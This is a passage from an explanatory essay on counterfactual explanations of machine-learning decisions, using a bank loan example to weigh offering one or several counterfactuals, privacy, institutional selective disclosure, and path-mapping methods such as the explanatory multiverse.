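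Correctly predicting the model's decision on a new case is better evidence that someone understands the model, and a successful plan is better evidence that they can act. Neither shows that they could find a flaw in the model. For example, someone might predict every decision of a biased model without noticing that the bias is wrong.

### Why a person may need a choice

The best argument for offering several counterfactuals is that, as Laugel and colleagues point out, the designers of an explanation usually don't know what its recipient needs, and distance is a poor substitute for that knowledge. This argument holds whether or not several counterfactuals help people understand the model better.

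In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the nearest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. A bank that offered only the nearest change would therefore often offer one the applicant did not prefer. After a further study with 41 people, the researchers built a model of how individuals choose, which predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) studied 362 people and found no correlation between the distance of a suggested change and whether they accepted it.

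The bank could instead ask what the applicant can change and then suggest one suitable route. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reviews research in which people preferred personalised plans to generic ones and were more satisfied when they could state their preferences. However, they did not consistently respond better to suggestions that followed those preferences.

Asking also intrudes on people's privacy. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of someone who can't work more shifts because of childcare. This person would have to tell the bank about their family circumstances to stop it from suggesting a higher income. If the bank offers a set of options instead, they can ignore that suggestion.

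### The cost of showing more

A longer list takes more effort to read, and nearly twice as many of Bove's participants complained of complexity when they saw 23 cards. Bove also cites earlier work in which too much information reduced people's trust.

The advice can also conflict. Some of the cards Swann got from DiCE recommended increasing savings, while others recommended reducing them. Both can describe a model correctly, especially if each change accompanies another one, but an applicant will struggle to see why. The conflict is useful to a developer, because a model that rejects people for having too much in savings may well have a flaw. Bove notes that DiCE was poorly suited to the type of model in the study, which may explain some of the stranger suggestions.

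The bank has its own reason to object to providing more counterfactuals, because each one discloses more of the model. In the simplified bank with eight kinds of applicant, a second counterfactual halved the number of models that remained possible. Upadhyay and colleagues note that institutions resist such disclosure to protect their property and to prevent applicants from gaming the system. Applicants game the system when they misstate their income, but not when they follow the explanation and pay off debt. The objection is therefore strongest for features that people can change on paper without changing the circumstances the model is meant to assess.

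### The power to choose what to show

A bank that can't disclose everything has to choose what to leave out. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argued in 2020 that this choice gives decision-makers largely unchecked power over the people who receive explanations. Even if every counterfactual the bank offers is true, it can select the ones that serve its own interests. If the applicant owes the £8,000 to the same bank, for example, the bank earns interest on the debt and might prefer to recommend a higher income than repayment. It could also leave out the postcode, since disclosing it would give the applicant grounds for a complaint.

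Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) warn in *Explanation Hacking* that demanding feasible and actionable explanations can itself encourage such abuse. Requiring feasibility seems to help the applicant, but it also gives the bank a respectable reason to omit race, sex or postcode, since people can't easily change them.

*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) proposes measuring the harm to someone who wants a different decision by how much more effort the best option the institution reveals takes than the best option that exists. If our applicant would need ten units of effort to raise their income and two to pay off the debt, a bank that mentions only income adds eight units. This extra effort can differ between social groups, so a selection of options that is harmless on average may still burden one group. The measure doesn't capture the loss to someone who wanted to contest the decision over a hidden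 postcode rule, because changing postcode may take no less effort than the options the bank revealed.

Showing more counterfactuals limits this power but doesn't remove it, since a bank could fill 23 cards with different incomes and debts. Huang and Grote's proposal to let applicants query the model goes further because the applicant chooses the question. An applicant who suspects discrimination can test for it instead of having to accept an irrelevant truth, such as that a PhD would have secured the job. But applicants can only ask about factors they think of, and a diverse set might include one they hadn't considered, such as postcode.

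### Grouping options and mapping paths

Designers can give applicants less to read without reducing the number of routes. One of Bove's filters groups the cards that change the same features, keeps only the card in each group that is closest to the applicant's present values, and sorts the remaining cards by how many features they change. For example, three cards about income become one, which makes the card about debt easier to find. LENS groups its explanations in much the same way.

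The comparison tools did not raise scores, but they may have helped people choose. In their written answers, ten people with the tools identified the most feasible changes, compared with four who had only the plain cards. The tools displayed a feasibility rating on each card, so this shows that people used the rating, not that they had worked out feasibility themselves. A domain expert had supplied the ratings, so someone else again had influence over the choice. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) uses grouping differently, explaining several similar cases together, such as cows at risk of the same disease.

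Lists treat each counterfactual as a separate destination, although the steps towards two of them may overlap. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, propose mapping all the paths from the factual to its counterfactuals, which they call the explanatory multiverse. They define three properties of a path:

- **Agency** is the number of different counterfactuals a person can still choose between at each step.
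- **Loss of opportunity** is the fall in the share of counterfactuals that the person can reach without undoing earlier steps.
- **Choice complexity** describes how early a path forces a person to commit. It is lower when paths stay together for longer before they separate.

Someone who earns £20,000 and owes £8,000 could raise their income to £45,000, or raise it to £25,000 and reduce their debts to £5,000. Both plans can begin with the same £5,000 rise in income, after which the person can decide whether to keep raising their income or pay off debt. A map shows this shared first step, whereas a list makes the plans look unrelated. If the person instead spends their savings on moving to a favoured postcode, they lose the opportunity to use that money to repay the debt.

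To compare paths of different lengths, Sokol and colleagues divide each into the same number of sections and record a fork where the gap between two paths exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the map merges paths that really differ. They warn that a large number of counterfactuals is likely to overwhelm people, so they designed the map to merge similar paths and rank the others. Experiments like Bove's could test whether people find a map of forks easier to use than a list.

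### Developers and experts as teachers

None of the experiments above asked developers to find a flaw in a model. The results don't transfer easily to developers, because they already have the model, can search a long list of counterfactuals with a program and don't need feasible suggestions.

Two dermatologists examined skin-cancer classifiers for DeGrave and colleagues, and as domain experts they could recognise a suspicious change in skin texture that most developers would miss. The study shows that experts can learn from many counterfactuals, but it had no comparison group that received only one per photograph.

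People have a simpler task when they repair a model with CFKD, because they judge one counterfactual at a time. Bender and colleagues point out that this takes knowledge of the subject but no training in data science. The tests with human teachers, on the follicle images and on Square, don't show how often different experts would agree or whether a second counterfactual helps them notice a shortcut.

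With DiDAE, one judgement can cover a whole direction, so a single mistake can mislabel hundreds of training images. The paper's first author made these judgements for the ImageNet photographs. There is still no study in which independent judges assess the image pairs without knowing which method produced them.

Automatic scores can't replace such a study. Bender and colleagues cite research in which heat maps helped people judge a model's decisions no better than similar training examples did, and automatic scores for the heat maps barely predicted how useful people found them in that task. A high diversity score could be just as poor a predictor of whether a developer will recognise a flaw.
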